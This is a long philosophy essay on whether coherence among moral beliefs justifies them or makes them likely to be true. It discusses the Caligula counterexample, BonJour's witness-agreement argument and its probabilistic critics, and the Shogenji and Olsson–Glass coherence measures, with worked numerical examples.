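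If realists are right, Caligula's coherent outlook is also false. He therefore illustrates both objections: his coherence has not brought him any closer to the moral facts, and his outlook is a coherent rival to any decent one. Gibbard's example is especially useful because it keeps the moral facts the same and changes the believer. To test whether beliefs about a book are isolated from the facts, one can imagine someone holding the same beliefs with no book there. But if cruelty is wrong, it is probably wrong necessarily, so there is no possible world in which Maya condemns cruelty and is mistaken.

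Some philosophers deny that a fully coherent Caligula is possible. Korsgaard's argument implies that he must value his own humanity in order to act for reasons at all, and that he then cannot consistently disregard everyone else's. The second step is doubtful, since Caligula can value his capacity to choose because it is his own. According to Beisbart and Brun, Folke Tersman has argued more generally that when beliefs are coherent enough, it is virtually impossible for one person to be justified in believing a claim while another is justified in denying it. His argument depends on a disputed assumption about how widely justification spreads through a system of beliefs. Even if it works, it shows at most that fully coherent thinkers would agree, and they could still all be wrong.

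Street accepts that Caligula is possible and is not troubled by him. As a constructivist, she holds that his reasons follow from his own values, so he has conclusive reason to torture and his coherent outlook is not false. According to *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a summary of her work on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, she replies to those who find this repugnant that real people are unlikely ever to meet the conditions for being like him. She also thinks that his reasons would seem less strange to anyone who could imagine him in full detail. Realists avoid the conclusion that he has reason to torture by saying that he is coherent but wrong, though they then have to explain why they are better placed than he is.

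Chappell's *Knowing What Matters* sets out Street's argument against one kind of moral realism. The argument has two premises: many incompatible moral outlooks can be coherent, and on this kind of realism, moral facts have no causal influence on which of them anyone accepts. It would then be a "striking coincidence" if the outlook that natural causes gave us were anywhere near the truth. Street compares moral realists to people who hold a lottery ticket and believe that it has won. She concludes that if there is an independent moral truth, we are probably as hopeless at recognising it as Caligula is.

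Chappell rejects the lottery analogy in the blog post *Moral Lottery* (2011). Knowing how a lottery works requires people to give every ticket the same chance of winning, but nothing similar requires them to give every coherent moral system the same chance of being true. Suppose Maya thinks her own outlook is 99 times as likely to be true as Caligula's. Learning that his is just as coherent as hers gives her no reason to change those odds.

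This reply blocks the conclusion that Maya must be nearly certain she is wrong. But comparing how coherent the outlooks are did not change her odds of 99 to 1, so coherence did nothing to favour her over Caligula. He can also give odds of 99 to 1 in favour of cruelty. Chappell can say that Caligula's odds are unreasonable, much as Sepielli said of the father who would not teach his daughter to drive, but they would then be unreasonable because of what they favour or where they came from.

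Caligula is only a possible person, and a possible counterexample does not show that coherence is a poor guide for actual people. If almost everyone begins with roughly correct moral convictions, most people who make their beliefs coherent may end up close to the truth. A realist can reasonably hope for this, but some philosophers also doubt the convictions people begin with, partly because evolution helped to shape them.

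### Support from outside morality

David Brink defends moral realism in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989). He accepts coherentism about justification, but he thinks moral beliefs should cohere with a person's non-moral beliefs as well as with each other. These include beliefs about psychology, society, and when moral judgment is reliable. People tend to judge badly when they are ignorant of the facts, have something to gain, or fail to imagine how others will be affected. Brink thinks judgments formed without these faults deserve more trust, and that when they fit into a system that also explains why they deserve it, their coherence is evidence that they are true.

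Non-moral beliefs do bring in information from the world. Maya's belief about pigs and pain depends on how pigs behave and what scientists have found in their nervous systems. If the evidence showed that pigs felt nothing, her verdict on pork would lose its support. Many cruel outlooks relied on false claims about the people they harmed, so coherence with good biology and psychology is a serious test for them. Caligula passes this test because his principle makes suffering good, and every accurate report that something hurts gives him another reason to do it. Evidence about non-moral facts can correct the conclusions a person draws from a moral principle without showing that the principle is wrong.

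Beliefs about reliability would have to distinguish the true outlook from the false one. Maya believes that sympathy helps her see what matters, while Caligula believes that it gets in the way. A disagreement like this about eyesight can be settled. Someone who doubts that a stick in water is really bent can take it out or run a hand along it, and optics explains why it looked bent. To check whether sympathy improves moral judgment, Maya would have to compare sympathetic verdicts with correct ones, but she needs moral judgment to identify the correct ones. She can collect evidence that self-interest changes people's verdicts, but she needs a moral view to say that it makes them worse.

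Beisbart and Brun consider a similar worry about their own account. If a moral belief survives because it fits a theory about which judgments to trust, its survival looks like more coherence rather than independent support. They reply that foundationalists use such theories too. A scientist uses a theory of her instrument to decide when to trust its readings, but the theory isn't what makes the instrument respond to the world. The reply shows that a belief about reliability can identify credibility that a judgment already has. Brink needs sympathetic and impartial judgments to actually be more likely to be true. If they are, then Maya's judgments carry input from the moral facts and Caligula's do not, even if she could never convince him of it. But then sympathetic and impartial judgments have initial credibility, which pure coherentism was supposed to do without.

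### Whether moral facts explain anything

Nicholas Sturgeon offers realists a more direct connection. He was answering Gilbert Harman, who compared moral observation with physics in *The Nature of Morality* (1977). In Harman's example, someone turns a corner, sees children setting fire to a cat, and judges that this is wrong. The judgment is as spontaneous as any belief about a red book. But Harman argued that the burning cat and the person's psychology and upbringing are enough to explain it. Whether the act is really wrong seems to make no difference to the explanation. By contrast, when a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and judges that a proton has passed, the proton is part of the best explanation of what she saw.

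Sturgeon replied in *Moral Explanations* (1985) that people constantly use moral facts to explain things. Hitler's moral depravity helps explain what he did, and what he did helps explain why people believe he was depraved. Sturgeon tests this explanation by asking what would have happened if Hitler had not been depraved. Hitler would not have ordered the killing of millions, and people would not now believe he was depraved. The belief therefore seems to depend on the moral fact the way the physicist's belief depends on the proton.

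Harman could object that this test takes a moral view for granted. To imagine Hitler without his depravity, we have to decide which traits to remove, and we choose his hatred and cruelty because we already think they are bad. Sturgeon accepts that the test assumes a moral view, but points out that the physicist depends on theory in the same way, since she could not conclude anything from a vapour trail without assumptions about protons.

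The comparison with physics is fair but limited, because Caligula can also pass Sturgeon's test. He admires a torturer and explains both the torturer's acts and his own admiration by the torturer's moral excellence. Had the torturer been less excellent, which for Caligula means less cruel, he would have tortured fewer people and Caligula would have admired him less. Caligula and Sturgeon can therefore each regard their own verdicts as responses to moral facts.

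Physicists with rival theories may each interpret the trails in their own terms, but they can still test the theories against each other, because sooner or later one theory predicts a trail that does not appear. It is hard to find a similar prediction that Caligula would get wrong. He and Maya agree about what cruel people do, how victims react, and whether a cruel regime is likely to provoke a revolt. They can predict all of this from the cruelty, without deciding whether cruelty is bad.

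None of this refutes Sturgeon's realism. He and Brink think depravity may consist in traits such as cruelty. If it does, then depravity has effects, and people who detect those traits detect a moral fact. Observation then gives Maya input about which people are depraved, but it does not establish that depravity consists in cruelty, which is the claim Caligula rejects. To defend that claim, she has to rely on her other moral judgments and hope that some of them are credible.

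### Bad starting points

Kelly and McGrath's *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) helps to separate fair objections to reflective equilibrium from unfair ones. Someone with bad starting points can follow the method faithfully and end up with false beliefs, but Kelly and McGrath do not count this against it, because they expect no method to guarantee the truth. The same can happen to a scientist with misleading data. They also do not object that people who start from different judgments may reach different results, since people with different evidence often do.

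Kelly and McGrath's own objection concerns justification. Suppose someone's considered judgments include the judgment that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. He holds it calmly and confidently, has nothing to gain from it, and finds principles that fit it. He has applied the method correctly, yet Kelly and McGrath deny that his conclusion is reasonable. Unlike the scientist with misleading data, who had some evidence for her theory, he has only his conviction.

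A defender of the method could require that people be justified in holding their starting judgments. This would exclude the random killer, but whatever justifies those judgments would then explain why the method succeeds when it does. Reflective equilibrium would only describe what people should do with justified judgments once they have them. Rawls's conditions for considered judgments do not ensure that the judgments are justified, because a person can be calm, informed and disinterested while believing something monstrous.

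Beisbart and Brun think that a suitably developed version of the method can survive this criticism. On their version, a position in reflective equilibrium must meet four conditions. It must be coherent, internally and with background theories. It must respect the commitments a person brings to the inquiry, at least enough that she doesn't end up with a theory of something else. It must do justice to goals such as simplicity, precision and breadth. And some of the commitments in the final position must have credibility independent of their coherence with the others.

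The first three conditions make prejudices harder to maintain. Beisbart and Brun's example is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely. A person may hold this belief firmly and have a rule that fits it, but she will have to give it up if she is also justified in accepting probability theory. They add that bad starting points may never lead to an equilibrium, in which case the method has justified nothing. Caligula, however, can satisfy all three conditions, because his principle is simple, has a very wide scope, and fits both his commitments and his knowledge of the world, so only the requirement of independent credibility can exclude him.

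This requirement is why Beisbart and Brun deny that reflective equilibrium implies coherentism. They trace the idea to Nelson Goodman, who held in 1952 that coherence can increase credibility but cannot create it from nothing. They leave the question of which moral commitments are credible to theories of intuition, memory, testimony and other sources of belief. In their view, a general theory of justification should not settle that question, just as it should not settle how well human eyes work. They find it plausible that a normal person's sense of what is credible matches actual credibility reasonably well, and they say that everyone who is not a sceptic about justification has to assume something similar.

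Kelly and McGrath could accept much of this, since it confirms that coherence is not enough. A moral realist would find the aim of the defence harder to accept. Beisbart and Brun tie the method to understanding a subject through a theory, and they allow that this kind of justification need not make beliefs more likely to be true. Superseded scientific theories can still provide some understanding. In ethics, a person may sensibly choose a principle that is easy to apply over a slightly more accurate one. An equilibrium could be well worth reaching for such reasons, but a realist could still ask whether its principles are true. Tersman must address that question because he defends the method as a way of finding moral truth.

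A realist can adopt Beisbart and Brun's fourth condition without sharing their aim, holding that some moral judgments are initially credible and that coherence makes them more so. How much initial credibility they need is an open question. Beisbart and Brun simply assume that coherence can raise modest credibility to the level that justification requires. In 1985 BonJour had taken the stronger view that beliefs with no credibility of their own could gain it by agreeing with one another, as the reports of unreliable witnesses seem to when they independently tell the same story.

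## Can agreement among beliefs create credibility where there was none?

BonJour took his example of unreliable witnesses who agree from C. I. Lewis. Lewis thought such agreement was strong evidence because a false witness has a great many stories to choose from. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he compared the chance of several false witnesses choosing the same story to the chance of drawing the only white marble from a huge collection several times in a row.

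Lewis attached two conditions. The witnesses must not have arranged their story beforehand, and each report must have some credibility on its own, however little. He was mainly interested in memory. He thought that if seeming to remember something gave no reason to believe it, no amount of agreement among memories would provide one.

BonJour agreed with Lewis that the reports must be independent, but denied that they need any initial credibility. He said that Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required". If enough habitual liars independently agreed, he argued, the only available explanation would be that they were telling the truth.

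If BonJour is right, moral realists could defend moral beliefs by pointing to agreement among those beliefs, without first showing that any single moral judgment is evidence of the truth.

### The proof

Let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that a claim A is true. BonJour's position seems to require three things at once:

- Conditional independence: the two reports are linked only through the truth or falsity of A
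- No individual support: P(A | E₁) = P(A), and P(A | E₂) = P(A)
- Joint support: P(A | E₁ and E₂) > P(A)

Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that these cannot all hold, and Erik Olsson proved a more general result in 2002. The proof assumes that all the probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1, and it uses only the rule for updating odds.

1. If E₁ leaves the probability of A where it was, its likelihood ratio must be 1. So P(E₁ | A) = P(E₁ | not-A), and the same goes for E₂.
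2. By conditional independence, P(E₁ and E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A), and likewise for not-A.
3. The likelihood ratio of the two reports together is therefore the product of their separate ratios, 1 × 1 = 1.
4. The odds on A after both reports equal the prior odds, so P(A | E₁ and E₂) = P(A), and joint support fails.

A third report multiplies the odds by 1 again, and so does a hundredth.

The beliefs in a moral outlook rarely all have the same content, so the more general result matters here. In an example from Olsson (2002), *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, Helen says that Robert has a gun and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. The two claims support each other. But suppose Helen and Peter are each just as likely to make their claim whether or not it is true. If nothing else relevant influences either of them, the pair of reports is equally likely under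 all four combinations of truth and falsehood, so hearing both reports leaves the probability of each combination unchanged.

### What agreement adds

Suppose Maya is 30 per cent confident that it is wrong to eat pork when there is other food, and several people independently tell her that they believe it. The table lists her resulting confidence for three likelihood ratios.

| People who agree | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2/3 |
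|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

With a ratio of 1.5, agreement works as Lewis expected. No single person would have persuaded Maya, but agreement among five makes the claim probable, and agreement among ten makes it nearly certain. With a ratio of 1, she learns nothing from their agreement, however many people she polls. With a ratio of two thirds, people are more likely to hold the belief if it is false, so the more of them agree, the less she should believe it.

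Olsson points out that agreement also adds nothing when reports can never be wrong, because a single report would then be enough to establish the truth. Coherence therefore helps only when reports are partly reliable.

Agreement can also help when the beliefs concern different things. Suppose Maya gives a probability of 0.2 to eating pigs and eating dogs both being wrong, 0.6 to neither being wrong, and 0.1 to each case in which only one is wrong. A judgment against eating pigs, with a ratio of 1.5, raises the probability that eating pigs is wrong from 0.30 to 0.39. An independent and equally credible judgment against eating dogs raises it further, to 0.44. The probability for pigs would stay at 0.39 if the judgment about dogs had a ratio of 1, or if the wrongness of eating one animal had no bearing on the wrongness of eating the other.

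### Ten suspects

BonJour's claim still seems right in many cases. In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects. Several witnesses, each as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, all independently name Smith. Smith probably did it, even though nobody had any reason to trust the witnesses.

These witnesses do have initial credibility, however. Assume that truth-tellers always name the culprit and that liars pick one of the nine innocent people at random. If Smith is guilty, a witness names him with probability 1/2, the chance that she is a truth-teller. If he is innocent, she names him with probability 1/18, because she must be a liar (1/2) and pick him from the nine (1/9). Her naming him is therefore nine times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, a likelihood ratio of 9. One such report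 raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10 to 50 per cent, and a second raises it to 90 per cent.

Olsson and Tomoji Shogenji pointed out that a witness has no credibility here only if she is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. Agreement among three such witnesses would still be surprising, because three liars would all name an innocent Smith by chance only once in 729 times. But the three witnesses are also 729 times as likely to be all liars as all truth-tellers, so the two figures cancel out and the probability that Smith is guilty stays at 10 per cent.

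Roche thinks BonJour used "no credibility" in a different sense, in which a report has none if the claim is exactly 50 per cent likely to be true given the report. The first witness's report against Smith fits that description, yet the second witness's report still raises the probability to 90 per cent. BonJour's wording supports this reading, since he described reports with negative credibility as "much more likely to be false than true".

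On this reading BonJour has a point. James van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, discusses a formula of Huemer's for two independent witnesses who give the same answer to a question. Suppose the question has n equally likely answers, and each witness has a probability p of giving the right one and is otherwise equally likely to give any of the wrong ones. The probability that the shared answer is right is

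(n − 1)p² / [(n − 1)p² + (1 − p)²]

If two people glimpse the last digit of a licence plate and each has a 30 per cent chance of naming it correctly, each is more likely to be wrong than right. But if they name the same digit, it is 62 per cent likely to be correct, because each does better than a random guess, which would be right 10 per cent of the time. If each had only a 10 per cent chance of being right, their agreement would leave the probability at 10 per cent, and if each had a 5 per cent chance, it would lower the probability to about 2 per cent.

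Van Cleve takes Lewis to have required witnesses who are right more than half the time. BonJour is right that a witness only has to do better than chance. Habitual liars can therefore be useful if they name the right person more often than a guesser would.

Doing better than chance is harder when a question has only two possible answers, as many moral questions do. If "wrong" and "not wrong" start out equally likely, and a person is right only 30 per cent of the time, her giving an answer is evidence against it. If two people are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, they are right 69 per cent of the time when they agree.

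Roche's reading would assign positive credibility to a report that lowered the probability of a claim from 90 to 60 per cent, even though such a report is evidence against the claim. The reading also does not refute Lewis's main condition, because the witness who named Smith raised the probability of his guilt before anyone agreed with her. Olsson considered this a serious problem for BonJour, whose theory was supposed to differ from Lewis's by not requiring initial credibility.

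Roche answers by separating credibility from justification. He adapts a case of BonJour's in which Norman is reliably clairvoyant but doesn't know it, and finds himself believing that the President is in New York. An observer who knew about Norman's power could treat his belief as good evidence. A coherentist can agree and still deny that Norman is justified, because nothing else he believes supports the belief. In *Why Bayesian Coherentism Isn't Coherentism*, McGrew (2015) similarly distinguishes how well justified a claim is from how much it supports another claim. She concludes that the theorem does not settle whether coherentists or foundationalists are right about justification.

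That may rescue coherentism as a theory of justification, but it doesn't help a realist who wants to know whether coherent moral beliefs are likely to be true. Norman's belief is evidence only because his clairvoyance works.

In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche also questions whether coherence should have to work for beliefs with no credibility at all. He observes that other theories of justification would fail a test that strict, because a belief can fit a person's evidence well even if the process that produced it is highly unreliable. He finds it fairer to start from ignorance about whether someone's ways of forming beliefs are reliable, treating reliability and unreliability as equally likely. But this assumption already grants each witness considerable credibility. In the example with ten suspects, even odds between truth-tellers and liars gave each witness a likelihood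 ratio of 9. Someone who shares Street's doubts about moral judgment would not accept even odds as a neutral starting point.

### Huemer's change of mind

Huemer called his 1997 argument a refutation of coherentism, but in *Weak bayesian coherentism* (2007) he argued that coherentists could reject some of its assumptions. His *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, which summarises a paper he published in 2011, explains how.

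He had included conditional independence to rule out witnesses who copy each other. He later realised that coherentists need only the weaker condition that, once the first witness has asserted A, the second is more likely to agree if A is true than if it is false.

Suppose that if A is true, there is a 0.3 chance that Ben and Chloe both believe it, perhaps because of the same lesson at school, and a 0.7 chance that neither does. If A is false, each has a 0.3 chance of believing it through some mistake of their own, independently of the other. Neither person's belief alone is evidence for A, because each has a 0.3 chance of believing it whether or not it is true. But the chance that they both believe A is 0.3 if it is true and only 0.09 if it is false. If Maya learns that they both believe it, her confidence in A should rise from 0.30 to 0.59.

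So two beliefs that are worthless separately can be good evidence together. Lewis's own account of independence allows for this, because he required only that witnesses be independent if the claim is false. Ben and Chloe meet that requirement but not the theorem's full condition, since if A is true, Ben's belief guarantees Chloe's.

Huemer noticed that if two people's beliefs support a claim together but not individually, then the absence of both beliefs must also support it, which few coherentists would want to say. The chance that neither Ben nor Chloe believes A is 0.7 if A is true and 0.49 if it is false, so learning that neither believes it should raise Maya's confidence from 0.30 to 0.38. The problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If Ben's belief alone makes no difference, and his belief together with Chloe's raises the probability of A, then his belief without hers must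 lower it. Since the absence of Chloe's belief also makes no difference on its own, the absence of both beliefs must raise the probability.

To avoid this, Huemer also restated what it means for a report to have no credibility of its own. Ben's belief should make no difference if Chloe doesn't share it, and hers should make no difference if he doesn't share it. In symbols,

P(A | E₁ and not-E₂) = P(A | E₂ and not-E₁) = P(A)

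Joint support is compatible with this condition, and the awkward consequence no longer follows. But the new condition brings back the initial credibility that BonJour wanted to do without. Suppose Maya learns that Ben believes A and has not yet heard from Chloe. If Chloe agrees, the probability of A will be higher than it was at the start, say 0.8. If she doesn't, it will be 0.3, as it was at the start. Maya's confidence should now be the average of these figures, weighted by how likely Chloe is to agree. If Chloe is as likely to agree as not, the average is 0.55, so Ben's belief has already raised the probability from 0.3. Ben's belief will raise the probability whatever the figures are, as long as Chloe might agree.

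Huemer concluded that probability theory alone does not refute coherentism, though he still found coherentism implausible. Under his revisions, a realist still has to connect beliefs with the truth. In the first version, Ben and Chloe have to be more likely to agree on A if it is true than if it is false. In the second, Ben's belief is some evidence for A before anyone asks Chloe.

### Agreement on details

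Police officers take more notice when two witnesses mention the same odd detail. In *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, Duddy (2013) argues that the impossibility results do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details.

Suppose Smith is 30 per cent likely to be guilty, and everyone in town dislikes him so much that they would accuse him whether or not he was. If he is guilty, the witnesses saw him in a hat of one of ten equally likely colours and will describe it correctly. If he is innocent, each witness will independently pick one of those colours at random. One witness's report that Smith did it in a green hat doesn't change the probability that he is guilty, because the chance of that report is one in ten either way. But the chance that two witnesses both say the hat was green is one in ten if Smith is guilty and one in a hundred if he is innocent, so their agreement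 raises the probability that he is guilty to 81 per cent.

No single report is evidence that Smith is guilty, and no witness copied another. The reports still have some credibility about Smith's hat, because a witness who really saw him would get its colour right. When the witnesses agree on the colour, that credibility becomes evidence of his guilt.

A moral parallel would be two people who condemn eating meat, as everyone around them does, but independently arrive at the same unexpected exception. Their agreement on the exception would suggest that they were responding to the same thing, which could be the moral truth, a shared temperament, or something they both once read.

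### Agreement and explanation

Ted Poston objects that agreement is distinctive because it needs explaining, and that probability theory misses this. His paper *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (2021) uses a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard, who treats coherence as a problem of choosing which claims to accept. In Poston's simple version, a person divides a set of claims into those she accepts and those she rejects. She scores a point for accepting two claims linked by explanation, and a point for accepting one of two conflicting claims and rejecting the other. The division with the most points is the most coherent.

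Poston first considers a single witness of unknown reliability, who may be truthful or misleading. Either hypothesis would explain why she spoke, and each scores 2. When a second witness agrees with her, Poston adds as evidence that their reports match and that nobody has observed any contact between them. The best division of the claims into accepted and rejected treats both witnesses as truthful and independent, and it scores 12. As BonJour thought, two agreeing reports therefore support the hypothesis that the witnesses are truthful, even though a single report does not.

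Counted the same way, the hypothesis that both witnesses are misleading and have colluded scores 11, losing by only one point because nobody observed any contact. Poston also assumes that misleading witnesses need to collude to agree. This is plausible if there are ten suspects, and so nine ways to be wrong, but not for a yes-or-no question, where two people who are both wrong give the same answer without colluding. For example, if Ben and Chloe are both mistaken about whether eating pork is wrong, they automatically agree.

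Poston's interpretation of the tie in the first case is also doubtful. He says that a person's confidence should not change when she hears one report, but a tie between "truthful" and "misleading" looks more like a probability of one half. In Smith's case, the probability would then rise from 10 to 50 per cent after one accusation.

Poston discusses a case in which both approaches give the same result. Tim and Tam each flip a coin to decide whether to report that an event happened. Both coins land heads, so both report that it did. Their agreement is no evidence of the event, and Poston leaves truth-telling out of the possible explanations because the set-up excludes it. In the other case, he included truth-telling from the start. A person who allows that witnesses may be telling the truth usually gives their reports some credibility already.

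Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, defends BonJour in another way, with a story from his home. One night he saw a curious shadow in his son's bedroom and dismissed it. A day later the boy, who was about two, said something like "snake", and a few days after that his six-year-old sister said it too. The children often made up games about animals, so neither remark would have meant much by itself. After the third incident Poston connected the three, emptied the room and found a snake.

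Poston accepts the theorem and its conclusion that agreement supports a claim only if the individual reports do. But he denies that a person has to give the reports any weight before noticing that they agree. He had treated the shadow and the remarks as irrelevant until he noticed that they fit together, which made him see that they were evidence.

Under ordinary Bayesian updating, someone who is certain that reports are random will stay certain however many of them agree. Poston compares her to someone who assumes a coin is fair and then gets 723 heads in 1,000 flips. She ought to reconsider her assumption, and he proposes that she return to her underlying standards of evidence and start again from them. He also offers a formal model that adds the claim "the evidence is coherent" as a separate piece of information. In that model, agreement can raise the probability of a claim, but Poston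 concedes that his conditions do not guarantee it. In some cases that satisfy them, agreement makes the claim less probable.

The snake story is a convincing account of discovery, but it doesn't show that agreement can create credibility. The snake was there all along and presumably caused the shadow and the children's remarks. If the reports had been unconnected to the snake, their agreement would have been a coincidence. Similarly, Maya might at first distrust all her moral judgments, then come to take them seriously because they fit together so well. She would be right to do so only if they had been responding to the truth before she noticed the fit.

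### Boosting credibility

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Van Cleve concluded in 2011 that coherence can boost existing credibility but cannot create it, which is the central claim of weak foundationalism. This conclusion holds for conditionally independent reports. When reports are not conditionally independent, as with Ben and Chloe's shared lesson or the green hat, agreement can support a claim that neither report supports alone, but only because the pattern of agreement depends on whether the claim is true.

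Van Cleve thinks that weak foundationalism requires too little. In *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, he points out that agreement among witnesses counts only if the witnesses really said what they seem to have said. If we had reason to think the whole trial was a dream, it would hardly matter how well the testimony fitted together. We therefore need good grounds to believe that the reports exist, and van Cleve argues that coherence cannot provide these grounds. Maya likewise needs to know what she actually judged about pigs and dogs.

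Van Cleve adds an argument from Bertrand Russell. Memories of a smell in the night and of a lid on the rubbish bin support each other only if one knows something about how skunks behave. People learn such generalisations from particular events they remember. If memories could give knowledge only by cohering, people would need to know the generalisations before they could gain knowledge from the memories that teach them. Russell concluded that some memories must be good enough for knowledge on their own. Van Cleve sees one way to avoid these conclusions, which is to hold that the reports and their coherence can support a belief even if the person does not know about them.

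A realist who asks only whether coherence makes moral beliefs more likely to be true can assume less than van Cleve demands. People need only be slightly more likely to judge that something is wrong when it is wrong than when it is not, but the weaker this tendency is, the more agreement the realist needs. If the likelihood ratio is 1.5, five independent judgments raise a probability of 0.30 to 0.76. If it is 1.01, the same increase takes 204 independent judgments.

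## Is a more coherent set of beliefs more likely to be true, all else equal?

Suppose that Maya's moral judgments do have some initial credibility and are conditionally independent. Bovens and Hartmann's *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003) describes it as common sense that a story's coherence is at least some reason to believe it. People who defend a moral outlook by its coherence usually need a stronger claim. Rival outlooks tend to be somewhat coherent too, so defenders have to claim that their own is more coherent and therefore more likely to be true.

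Two theorems count against the greater-probability claim, the claim that a more coherent set of beliefs is more likely to be true, all else equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved one, and Erik Olsson proved the other. Both apply even when the beliefs are credible and independent.

### Adding an explanation

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that making a set of beliefs more coherent often makes it less likely to be true, because a belief that explains the others is also one more belief that may be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with an example. Jane says Tweety is a bird, and Carl says Tweety cannot fly. Their claims fit badly together, because most birds can fly. Then Rick says Tweety is a penguin, which explains how Jane and Carl can both be right. The three claims are more coherent than Jane's and Carl's alone, but they are less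 likely to be all true, since Tweety might be some other flightless bird.

For example, suppose Tweety is equally likely to be any of 100 animals: 49 birds that can fly, 49 cats, an ostrich and a penguin. The probability that Tweety is a bird that cannot fly is 2 per cent, and the probability that Tweety is a penguin is 1 per cent.

Bovens and Olsson (2002), in *Believing More, Risking Less*, replied that these are the wrong probabilities to compare. What Jane, Carl and Rick each said is evidence, so the fair comparison is between the probability of two claims given two reports and the probability of three claims given three reports. Bovens and Olsson gave an example in which the larger and more coherent set is more probable on this comparison. Cross (1999), in *Coherence and truth conducive justification*, had similarly observed that Klein and Warfield's result concerns unconditional probabilities,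 and argued that it does not count against BonJour's theory.

The same can happen with Tweety. Suppose each informant is five times as likely to make a claim when it is true as when it is false. To take the reports into account, we can start with the number of animals of each kind and divide by five for every report that would be false of that kind.

| Kind of animal | Before any report | After Jane and Carl | After Rick as well |
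|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ostrich | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Birds that can fly | 49 | 9.8 | 1.96 |
| Cats | 49 | 9.8 | 1.96 |
| Total | 100 | 21.6 | 5.12 |

After Jane and Carl have spoken, the probability that both are right is 2 out of 21.6, or about 9 per cent. After Rick has spoken, the probability that all three are right is 1 out of 5.12, or about 20 per cent.

This is consistent with the rule that adding a claim to a set cannot by itself make the whole set more probable. Once Rick has spoken, the probability that Jane and Carl are both right is 23 per cent, which is more than the 20 per cent for all three. The probability rose because Rick supplied new evidence. If he had said "penguin" only to reconcile the other two reports, his remark would have been no evidence, and the probability that all three claims are true would have been 1 out of 21.6, or about 5 per cent.

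Klein and Warfield are therefore right about explanations that people adopt only to make sense of their other beliefs. Maya thinks that it is wrong to eat dogs but fine to eat pigs, and she could reconcile these verdicts by adding that people owe loyalty to the kinds of animals they live with. If she already believed this from thinking about friendship, her belief could be evidence, as Rick's report is. If she accepts it only because it lets her keep both verdicts, her beliefs are more coherent, but it is less likely that all of them are true.

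Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, thinks we should ask whether coherence makes each particular belief more likely to be true, rather than the whole set. People want true beliefs, he argues, and a person who cared only about having no false ones could do very well by believing almost nothing. In Klein and Warfield's own example, a detective believes that Mr Dunnit committed a murder. Dunnit had a motive and several witnesses say they saw him do it, but another credible witness says she saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the distant witness mistook for him. Adding the twin to her beliefs gives the detective one more chance of being wrong about something, but also more reason to think that Dunnit is guilty.

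Tweety's case supports Merricks too. The probability of Jane's claim that Tweety is a bird rises from 55 to 62 per cent after Rick speaks. But Merricks compares the probability of Dunnit's guilt with and without the assumption that the twin exists. The detective is entitled to that assumption because she has evidence for it. If she had merely imagined a twin to save her theory, Dunnit would be no more likely to be guilty than before.

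### Two measures of coherence

It is easy to agree that the story about Tweety is more coherent with the detail that Tweety is a penguin. But testing whether more coherent sets are more probable in general requires a way to compare the coherence of any two sets, and philosophers have proposed several measures.

Olsson explains why the coherence of a set is not the same as the prior probability that all its members are true. If two witnesses both say that Steve committed a robbery, they agree completely. If one says that Steve, Martin or David did it and the other says that Steve, John or James did it, they agree much less. Yet in each case both statements are true only if Steve did it, so the joint probability is the same.

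Tomoji Shogenji proposed in 1999 to measure coherence by dividing the probability that all the claims are true by what it would be if the claims had no bearing on each other. Olsson and David Glass separately suggested a measure of overlap in 2002, which divides the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is.

Shogenji: P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

Olsson–Glass: P(A and B) / P(A or B)

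Let A be the claim that it is wrong to eat pigs and B the claim that it is wrong to eat dogs. Suppose A has a probability of 0.5, B has a probability of 0.6, and the probability that both are true is 0.45. The probability that at least one is true is then 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.65.

Shogenji: 0.45 / (0.5 × 0.6) = 1.5

Olsson–Glass: 0.45 / 0.65 = 0.69

A Shogenji score of 1.5 means that learning either claim is true makes the other 1.5 times as probable. If Maya learned that it is wrong to eat dogs, her confidence that it is wrong to eat pigs should rise from 0.5 to 0.75. A score of 1 means that the claims are irrelevant to each other, and the score has no upper limit. The Olsson–Glass score runs from 0, for claims that cannot both be true, to 1, for claims true in exactly the same circumstances. Maya's two claims score 0.69, which means that if at least one is true, there is a 69 per cent chance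 that both are.

Both measures also apply to larger sets of claims. Shogenji's divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities, and the Olsson–Glass measure divides the probability that all are true by the probability that at least one is.

The table applies them to variations on Olsson's robbery, with ten equally likely suspects.

| What the two witnesses say | Joint probability | Shogenji | Olsson–Glass |
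|---|---|---|---|
| Both say Steve | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Both say Steve, Martin or David | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1 |
| One says Steve, Martin or David; the other says Steve, John or James | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The two measures treat complete agreement among witnesses differently. The Olsson–Glass overlap measure always scores it 1, while Shogenji's measure gives it a higher score when the witnesses agree on something more specific. Olsson suggests that the overlap measure captures how much claims agree, while Shogenji's captures how striking their agreement is.

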